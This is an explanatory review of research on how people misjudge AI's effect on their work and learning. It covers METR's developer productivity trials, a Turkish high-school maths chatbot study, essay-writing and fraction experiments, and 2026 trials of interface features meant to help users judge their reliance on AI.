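Even someone who knows exactly which parts of their work came from an AI may not know how much time it saved them, because they need a good idea of how long the work would have taken without it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared programmers' estimates of this saving with a measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

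The slowdown occurred with older tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR now thinks newer ones probably speed such programmers up. The trial is still useful because it measured how AI affected the programmers' working time, and the programmers were also asked what they thought the effect was.

### A coin flip for each task

Sixteen developers took part. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided by a simulated coin flip whether to allow AI on each task. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them $150 an hour for both.

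Developers recorded their active working time on each task, including changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code, but not the days spent waiting for that review. These records seem to have been accurate. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times developers reported and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly longer. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with the model

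log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, but the model put the difference at 19%.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
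| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The slowdown may therefore have been small, but even if it was only 2%, the developers' final estimate would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

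Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the result. They do not rule out that AI was speeding up most developers, or that better ways of using the same tools would have helped. They found some evidence that AI slowed people more on familiar kinds of task, so someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot of time.

### What the developers had to judge

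The 19% slowdown comes from the developers' own time records, so they knew how long their tasks had taken. They misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and nobody did the same task both with and without it. Comparing their AI tasks with their other tasks would not have helped much, because each developer had only about 15 tasks of varying lengths. Even with all 246 tasks, METR could only place the slowdown between 2% and 39%.

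Developers could, however, notice that they were typing less and searching less for information. Without AI, this usually means that a task is taking less time. With AI, some of the time saved goes into writing prompts and checking replies, so typing and searching less is a less reliable sign that the work is going faster.

The developers' forecasts were badly calibrated overall but did distinguish better uses of AI from worse ones. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, a third or more, and the slowdown was greater where they expected less help. These comparisons rest on small groups of tasks.

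The developers' estimate of a 20% saving came from a single question at the end of the study. It can't show whether they noticed AI slowing them down on particular tasks, and some of them did. One wrote of having "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it without AI. Developers may have noticed individual losses like this but given them too little weight in their overall estimate.

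### Why the work took longer but seemed quicker

METR had people label screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. The analysis covers 84 hours of work on 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent some of their time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more.

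The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% waiting. For a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting, which is less than the 19 extra minutes even before allowing for any coding time that AI saved. The recordings support reviewing and waiting as partial causes of the slowdown, but prompting, idle time or other work must have contributed too. The labellers started with shorter recordings, so the shares may differ for longer tasks.

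Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they reviewed a lot of code that they didn't use. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay.

The work may have seemed quicker because it took less effort, but the recordings can't be used to test this because they don't show how hard the work felt. In interviews, one developer said that using AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided. They may have been willing to give up some speed for comfort, but that would not explain why they thought they had been faster.

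Yu and colleagues measured both time and effort on much simpler tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists. People took 86 seconds on average with a chatbot and 94 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But chatbot users rated the work clearly less effortful, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A separate group, who only predicted the times, estimated unaided work fairly accurately at 99 seconds but expected work with AI to take 43. They may have thought mainly about how fast a chatbot answers. The people who used one took 49 seconds to finish a prompt and another 38 to deal with the reply.

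In a related experiment, the same team found a correlation of only 0.26 between how long a task took and how much effort people reported (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*). Someone who judges time by effort will therefore often be wrong. Neither experiment shows that METR's developers made this mistake, because the people who misjudged the times had not done the tasks.

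Prior expectations are another plausible explanation. The developers' estimate moved only from 24% to 20% during the study. Similarly, ChatGPT users' estimates of their scores on logic problems barely changed after they had done the problems. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%. AI slowed developers down in METR's trial and sped them up in the Copilot trial, yet both groups reported a moderate benefit. This would fit with people relying largely on a general belief about AI, though two trials with such different tasks are weak evidence.

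Becker and colleagues also list overoptimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. The developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but people who believe a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop, so a mistake in monitoring can lead to a mistake in control.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. More developers were now using agents, AI tools that carry out many steps of a programming task on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data did not reliably measure how much AI was helping.

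METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest a speedup, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

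Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately favourable to AI.

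However, nobody measured how long the withheld tasks would take without AI. The 20 hours was a developer's guess, and developers in the first trial had misjudged how their time with AI compared with their time without it. Developers who are most convinced that AI saves them time are also the least likely to work without it, which is how they could find out if they were wrong.

People's sense of a normal pace may also change as they do less unaided work. In interviews for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators had come to judge even their manual work by the speed they reached with AI. One found it frustrating to spend a full day on something that took 15 to 30 minutes with AI. The interviewees also did a lot of work to make the AI's output usable, but others overlooked this work when evaluating their productivity.

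Agents also make time savings harder to judge, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. Some told METR that they found it hard to say how long a single task had taken. In such cases, even the time taken with AI is uncertain, though developers in the first trial had recorded it accurately.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from choosing tasks that suit AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the tools are improving, but the pilot had no unaided group, so it can't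 show how much time either model saves.

### Whether people still misjudge the benefit

Developers now report much larger gains than in 2025. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both sets of estimates could be right, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even though the project hardly needed one.

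The survey had no measured times to compare with these estimates. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR said its own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had collected both self-reports and field-experiment results from the same people.

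*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small test from October 2026 in which developers at a company attempted six programming tasks with or without an AI agent. On the first day, those with the agent took at least as long on every task as those without it, and finished only three of 12 attempts in time. They also rated the tasks slightly harder, at 2.75 on average compared with 2.5 without AI. The developers therefore did not find the slower method easier, but the difference in ratings is tiny and they were not estimating time saved.

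Comparisons between studies are more common but harder to interpret. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, found that perceived benefits were more consistently positive than objective ones. But the two kinds of evidence often come from different people doing different work, and people may mean more than speed when they call themselves productive. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour, so many evidently liked the tool without believing it saved them much time.

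Developers may also be right about their own work but overlook the extra time others spend on it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of coding, meetings and other work at 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and asked for revisions more often. A developer who writes code faster does not directly experience this extra reviewing time. Surveys can miss it too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) notes that its own question on hours saved left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

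Using AI more does not necessarily correct people's estimates. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, some people did two simple tasks with a chatbot and others did them alone. Afterwards, those who used the chatbot were less inclined to think similar tasks would be faster without it. They also chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group, although it saved no time on tasks like these.

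Learning about past mistakes may have more effect. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. METR tentatively attributes this to the employees knowing about the 2025 trial and making their estimates more accurate as a result. But they may have adjusted too far, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

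## Students who practised with AI: the feeling of learning and test results

Students who practise with a chatbot have to judge how much they will be able to do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Practising with a plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. Yet these students did not rate their learning or exam performance measurably lower than other students did.

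### Maths practice with two chatbots

In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. The teachers had paired every exam problem with a similar practice problem.

Only the practice period differed between groups. The control group had course notes and a textbook. A second group also had a chat window with GPT-4, which was told to help solve the problem. In a third group, the model was given the correct solution and common mistakes, and was told to give hints but never the full answer. The scores below for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each tool.

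| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The 17% drop is about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. A simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had planned in advance found a drop of 3.5 points, or 11%. The guarded tutor had no measurable effect on exam scores, although it had more than doubled practice scores.

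When the researchers gave the plain chatbot each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students did not lose the most marks on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to solve by a wrong method, as they should have if they had learned wrong methods from it. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students should have found arithmetic errors easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying the answers.

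The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that by the fourth session, 36% of students' first messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer and another 26% just repeated the question. Students with the guarded tutor more often began by proposing their own answer or asking for help.

### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done on the exam. The plain-chatbot group's exam scores were about a fifth of a standard deviation below the control group's. On a roughly comparable scale, they rated their exam performance only 0.02 lower than the control group did, with a margin of error of 0.15, so they probably did not notice the full drop. They rated their learning 0.08 lower, with a margin of 0.16, so they may have sensed some of the loss. The true margins are probably wider, because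 these calculations do not account for similarities between classmates.

The students with the guarded tutor learned as much as the control group but misjudged themselves more clearly. They rated their exam performance 0.13 higher than the control group did but scored no higher. Even a tool that prevents the loss of learning can therefore make students overrate themselves.

The wording of the question may partly explain the plain-chatbot result. The answers included "Above Average", "Average" and "Below Average", and everyone in a class had the same tool. A student who compared themselves with their classmates could correctly answer "Average" even if the chatbot had made the whole class do worse. Like METR's developers, students also could not see how they would have done without AI.

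Students in both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the control group for AI help during the exam. This may have been reasonable, since AI had raised their practice scores. But a student who correctly believes that a chatbot helps them solve problems can still misjudge how much they have learned from it.

### Why easy practice can feel like learning

A judgement of learning is a person's prediction of how well they will later remember or do something they have studied. The Turkish students gave their ratings after the exam, but they may have relied on some of the same cues people use to make such predictions, such as how well the practice went. In the control group, average practice and exam scores differed by only four points. A typical student who expected to do as well in the exam as in practice would have been 15 points too optimistic with the plain chatbot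 and 33 points too optimistic with the guarded tutor.

This may be why the guarded-tutor group overrated its exam performance. The overestimate was much smaller than one might expect from those 33 points, perhaps because the students had just taken the exam and knew which problems they had struggled with. Asking students to predict their performance before the exam would show how far practice alone misleads them.

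Practice scores are a poor guide to what students have learned because they include whatever help the student had. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to work out 5/6 − 1/3 and read that 1/3 equals 2/6, so the answer is 3/6, or 1/2. The student may understand every step, but in an exam they would have to think of converting thirds to sixths themselves. Reading the solution gives them no practice at this and no evidence about whether they could do it.

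Students may also take difficulty as a sign that they are learning little, though it can help make practice effective. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but improve later recall, such as testing oneself instead of rereading. In a 2019 experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, which did not involve AI, physics students at Harvard learned more in classes where they worked on problems than in polished lectures, but felt they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues cite this as a similar mismatch.

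Some evidence suggests that chatbots affect these cues. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Urban and colleagues in which ChatGPT made a task seem less difficult and students put less effort into it. Students' opinions of ChatGPT's usefulness also affected their self-ratings and made their judgements of learning less accurate.

But easy practice does not always harm learning. The guarded-tutor group had by far the highest practice scores and still did as well in the exam as students who had worked without AI. How easy the practice is probably matters less than whether students do the part of the work they need to learn.

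### Deciding what to hand over

Asking for an answer instead of working it out is an act of metacognitive control. In a 2016 review, *Cognitive Offloading*, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert proposed that people decide whether to rely on their own abilities or an external aid partly by judging how well each would work. These judgements draw on general beliefs about their abilities and on feelings during the task, so two equally capable people may choose differently. The link between doubting one's memory and setting reminders fits this account. People who always hand a task over, like the developers who would not work without AI, never find out whether they could do it alone.

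People may also hand over work because they benefit from it. In the Turkish trial, both practice and exam scores counted towards students' final grades. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 14 points and lowered exam scores by five, so copying answers may have improved a student's final grade, depending on how the school weighted the two. A student could have copied answers knowing that they were learning less. Students' requests for answers are evidence that they relied on the chatbot, and the exam results are evidence that this harmed their learning, but neither shows that they were unaware of the harm.

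### Essays and "metacognitive laziness"

Fan and colleagues introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" to describe learners who depend on AI, hand it the work of regulating their own thinking, and connect that work less well with the task. Their experiment is often cited as evidence that AI causes this in students.

In 2023, 117 university students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035. They wrote in English, their second language, and then had an hour to revise. While revising, 35 students could consult GPT-4, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 had software that gave feedback on their text, and 30 had no extra help. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to give advice without writing the essay, though some students pasted its example sentences into their essays.

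The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, by about two points more than each of the other groups. But the groups did not differ measurably in how much they had learned about AI in education, or in their scores on a test about AI in healthcare, which was meant to measure whether they could apply their knowledge elsewhere. These results show no loss of learning with ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence either way because the groups were small and everyone had spent two hours reading and writing before anyone received help.

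The evidence about laziness comes from Fan and colleagues' logs of students' page views, clicks, mouse movements and typing. They sorted these actions into processes such as planning, monitoring and evaluation. For example, they counted scrolling through the instructions or the scoring guide as "orientation", which means working out what the task required.

Students who used ChatGPT planned and monitored their work about as often as students without help, and consulted the instructions and scoring guide more. If ChatGPT had made them lazy, we would expect them to have done these things less. They also reported about as much effort as the other groups. Like the students with a human expert, they spent more of their activity on writing and less on reading. Only the feedback software led students to evaluate their work more, perhaps because it was designed to prompt them to check their essays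 against the scoring guide.

Later accounts of Fan and colleagues' experiment tend to leave out some of its results. Hossain and Nawmi describe the AI-assisted writers as less engaged in orientation and evaluation, but these writers were no less engaged than the students who had no help. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the experiment to support a claim that handing metacognitive work to AI can reduce motivation, but Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in motivation between the groups.

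The evidence for laziness is mainly the order in which students did things. ChatGPT users tended to go back to the chatbot after writing or evaluating, while students without help more often went back to the reading or the instructions. Students with a human expert switched between consulting the instructions and evaluating their essay more often than ChatGPT users did.

Students may have gone back to the chatbot simply because it was a sensible way to save time. They had an hour to improve an essay against a scoring guide, and ChatGPT was good at helping with that. Rereading the sources might have taught them more, but would probably have raised their scores more slowly.

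Students with ChatGPT also had a partly different task, since they had to read its advice and decide what to use. The researchers labelled all interaction with the chatbot as "other", so they would not have counted it as evaluation if a student asked whether the essay met a criterion and thought carefully about the reply. The comparison with students who had a human expert is fairer because those conversations were also labelled "other". Even in that comparison, Fan and colleagues highlighted differences of more than ten percentage points without reporting whether chance could explain them.

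Economising on effort or doing a different task would therefore explain the records at least as well as laziness. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. They asked students how competent they felt at the task, but not how much they thought they had learned. The ChatGPT users rated their competence at 2.8 out of 5 on average, the same as students without help, so writing better essays had apparently not inflated their sense of their own ability.

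### Fractions after the chatbot had gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the effects of a single short session with AI. They ran three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people in the United States in total. Participants worked on problems either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solutions. Everyone then tried the same three problems without AI. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

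| Task | Solved after AI help | Solved after working alone | Skipped after AI help | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, presumably because weak solvers could get the answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, they selected people by a short test before the AI was available. The gap in test scores was six percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

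The evidence that AI lowered later scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people give up. The two measures overlap because a skipped problem counted as wrong. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they tried, while the others solved about 83%. In reading comprehension, the figures were about 83% and 90%. Skipping therefore explains only part of each gap in overall scores.

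The AI users may have missed the benefit of practising rather than lost any skill, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as an impairment. Those who worked alone had practised throughout the session and saw the correct solution to each fraction problem they got wrong. One of the three fraction problems in the final test was identical to a practice problem, which would have favoured anyone who had worked it out before. The researchers tested participants immediately, so it is unknown whether the difference lasted.

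Test results seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI.

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that asking for hints protects learning. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had practised without AI and had done about equally well on the initial test, so the people who ignored the assistant probably differed in some other way, such as motivation. Those who asked for hints may also have differed in some such way.

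Liu and colleagues did not ask participants to predict their unaided scores or say how much they had learned, so it is unknown whether participants foresaw the drop. The researchers told them in the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered, so even those who expected to do badly without AI had little reason to practise.

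One of the researchers' explanations involves metacognition. They suggest that people who seldom work through difficulties alone do not find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. They also suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The system administrators had similarly come to judge manual work by the speed they reached with AI. The experiments tested neither explanation. Asking people to predict their score just before the final three problems would have helped to test the first.

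### Heavy users who reported learning more

A study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea compared students' perceived learning with their test scores. According to AlphaGalileo's *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, the researchers divided learning into understanding a concept, solving problems and reviewing the answers, and randomly assigned 88 university students to use GPT-4o at different stages.

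*You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that students who used AI for problem solving scored higher on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concepts. But within the problem-solving group, those who relied on AI most scored lower, though they reported learning more and being more satisfied.

The researchers assigned the stage at which students used AI, but not how heavily they relied on it. The study therefore does not establish that high dependency "lowers" test scores, as the press release's headline says, or that the tool produced false confidence, as Illingworth concludes. Students who found the problems hard may have relied on AI more, and they would probably have scored lower anyway.

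These students may have been right that they learned more. Someone who starts out knowing very little can learn a lot and still get a lower score than a classmate who already knew most of the material. To show that the heavy users were mistaken, researchers would have to compare how much those users felt they had learned with how much they improved.

Survey evidence has a similar problem. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) used answers from 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities to examine how trust in AI and routine use relate to habits such as reflection and critical thinking. Even if students who use AI more report thinking less, AI may have changed their habits, or students who dislike mental effort may be more likely to use AI. Students who report thinking less about their coursework have also, to some extent, noticed that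 they do.

Research on AI and thinking relies heavily on self-reports. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, identified 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and most of those used self-reports. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared students' reports of their reliance with chat logs. However, the students were making short academic decisions, so the experiment does not show whether they would notice learning less.

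### When AI tutoring helped

Students can also learn more with AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group's scores rose by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The ChatGPT and human tutor groups' gains did not differ significantly.

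ChatGPT's help included worked solutions, so being shown how to solve a problem does not in itself prevent learning. The comparison group also matters, because the people who had this help did better than people who had none, whereas the control group in Turkey had notes and a textbook, and Liu and colleagues' control groups saw worked examples or tips. Practising with AI can be better than practising without help and still be worse than practising with ordinary materials.

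KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 Harvard physics students. They learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their dorms as in their usual class, and in less time. The experiment compared the tutor with a class, so it does not show whether students would have learned as much by studying the same material alone.

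The rules given to the AI may also matter. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could not answer for them and instead focused on strategy and reflection. The researchers concluded that AI used this way can support students' regulation of their own learning. The guarded tutor in Turkey worked on a similar principle and avoided the loss of learning that occurred with the plain chatbot.

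But its users still overrated their exam performance, and they rated the practice sessions as more useful than the control group did. A student who enjoys working with an AI tutor and finds the problems easier may be learning twice as much as usual or no more than before. They could judge this better by trying a similar problem later without the chatbot than by relying on how the practice felt.

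## Trials of ways to help users monitor their reliance

Students can find out what they have learned by later trying a similar problem without the chatbot, but they have to think of doing so. Researchers have tried to build checks of this kind into AI systems, so that people don't have to remember them. In three trials from 2026, some features improved people's judgement of their work but not the work itself, while others improved only the work.

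### Making people think before they accept advice

Before chatbots became common, designers of decision aids often had the system explain its recommendation, hoping people would notice bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a more intrusive method called cognitive forcing, in which people have to think before they can accept the AI's advice. For example, they might have to commit to their own answer first, or wait for the AI's answer to appear. The idea came from medicine, where researchers had proposed checklists to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too quickly.

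In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Cognitive forcing acts on metacognitive control by delaying users' acceptance of advice. It adds no information about whether the advice is right, so it mainly helps people who could find the error if they looked. Someone who thinks for a minute may realize that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle can't cost 10 cents, but more thought won't help them work out which animal is on the bow of a ship in a film they have never seen.

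### Four additions to a chatbot

Welsch and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, compared several ways to help people judge their work with a chatbot. The title refers to the general notices that chatbots often display. Even a warning about a specific bias had failed to protect writers using autocomplete. To find alternatives, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 11 experts and classified the ideas by when each takes effect, whose competence the user has to judge (their own or the system's), and who supplies the cue for judging it.

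They then had 917 people work on 12 planning and organising problems with an AI assistant. One group used the plain assistant, and each of the others had one addition:

- a reliability card for each task
- contrasting replies, which gave people different answers to compare
- pause points
- reflection after each problem

The reliability cards and the contrasting replies made people's estimates of their performance more accurate and reduced their overconfidence. When Welsch and colleagues considered all the answers together, these two additions also made people's confidence a better indicator of which answers were right. The researchers do not attribute these benefits to pauses or reflection, and they did not establish that any of the four additions improved people's solutions.

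The results may differ because a card or a second reply gives people new information, while a pause or a request to reflect leaves them with the cues they already had. If a plan seems sound because it reads well, it may seem just as sound after a pause. The successful additions also fit the idea that people judge their aided work largely by their general opinion of the AI, which a card can replace with information about the task at hand.

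Showing users more of the AI's reasoning does not seem to have the same effect. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of showing a model's reasoning to 559 people, who overestimated their scores whichever version they saw.

### Knowing which problems are hard

Welsch and colleagues found better discrimination across all the answers but did not establish an average gain within single problems. This matters because people can get better at recognising hard problems without getting better at recognising their own mistakes.

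Suppose ten people each solve an easy problem and a hard one. Eight get the easy one right, and two get the hard one right. With a plain chatbot, everyone is 80% confident in both answers. When the chatbot displays a card saying that it often fails on problems like the hard one, everyone lowers their confidence in that answer to 40%.

| | Plain chatbot | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the easy problem (8 of 10 right) | 80% | 80% |
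| Confidence on the hard problem (2 of 10 right) | 80% | 40% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUC across all answers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| AUC within each problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. With the card, the right answer has the higher rating in 64 pairs, the lower rating in four and the same rating in 32. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.8. Overconfidence falls from 30 points to 10. But on the hard problem, the two people who were right are as confident as the eight who were wrong, so nobody has learned anything specific to their own answer.

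This is still useful because someone with limited time now knows which problem to recheck. It also shows more than a general loss of confidence, since a card that made everyone lower all their ratings by the same amount would reduce overconfidence without changing the AUC.

A card that is the same for everyone working on a task can hardly do more than this. Contrasting replies could help within a single problem, since a person might see that one plan breaks a rule the other follows. But if they can't tell which plan is better, they learn only that the problem is difficult. There may have been a gain within problems that was too small for the experiment to detect.

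An earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also found better judgement without better work. People became better at spotting an AI's doubtful answers but could not correct them. Rechecking a plan also takes effort, and some people may have lowered their confidence rating instead. Welsch and colleagues conclude that designers should treat monitoring and performance as separate targets.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 5,151 people, adding indicators of the AI's confidence or its sources to answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators affected people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This suggests that indicators matter most for the many questions where users never find out whether the AI was right.

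People also have to understand the indicator. In interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, Augenstein and colleagues found that participants interpreted an AI's "confidence" in many ways. They considered sources crucial, but worried about how reliable the sources were and how much work checking them would take. They were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

### Explanations and the decision to delegate

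Information about an AI can also change what people think of their own judgement. *Knowing (not) to know*, a summary of research on explainable AI, describes two experiments in which experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. The experts had a financial or other incentive to do well. Some first received an explanation of how the AI made its predictions.

According to *Knowing (not) to know*, the explanation brought experts' confidence closer to their performance. To some extent, it also made their confidence vary more with how well they did. They then delegated more often and with better results.

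These benefits appeared only when the explanation showed experts that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less confident. For example, an estate agent who values homes mainly by location might learn that the AI gives more weight to floor area, and begin to doubt valuations that had seemed obvious.

But disagreement doesn't show who is right. According to the same research, explanations may lower experts' confidence even when the experts are performing well. An expert who learns that the AI's reasoning differs from theirs might delegate a prediction they would have got right. Overall, the experts in these experiments delegated more effectively, so their doubts were more often useful than harmful.

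Better self-knowledge made these experts rely on AI more. If every fall in reliance counted as a success, this result would have been classed as a failure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) treats ignoring an AI's good advice as a problem, as well as accepting its bad advice. Cards and warnings that lower people's confidence in an AI could cause them to ignore good advice even as they accept less bad advice.

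### Showing learners how they used the assistant

Users can also get feedback on their own behaviour. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 trial in which 704 people in Britain practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then took a test of six new problems without AI. Most groups practised with an assistant that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for the answer. The researchers told these groups in advance that the test would be unaided.

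Some participants received feedback after each practice problem, which a language model wrote from the record of their chats. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. A chart placed the work on a four-step scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback did not include advice on how much help to ask for next time.

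Participants in another group earned ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. A further group had both the feedback and the reward. The table leaves out both of these groups.

| | No AI | Assistant only | Assistant with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 146 | 137 | 144 |
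| Practice problems solved | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | – | 18% | 13% |
| Score on the unaided test | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Mental effort in practice (9-point scale) | 7.63 | 7.55 | 7.24 |

Across the four groups with an assistant, feedback cut the odds of asking for the full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50% (odds ratio 1.51). These effects look larger than the differences in the table partly because the model estimates the change for an individual, which is usually larger than the change in a group's average when people differ as much as they did here.

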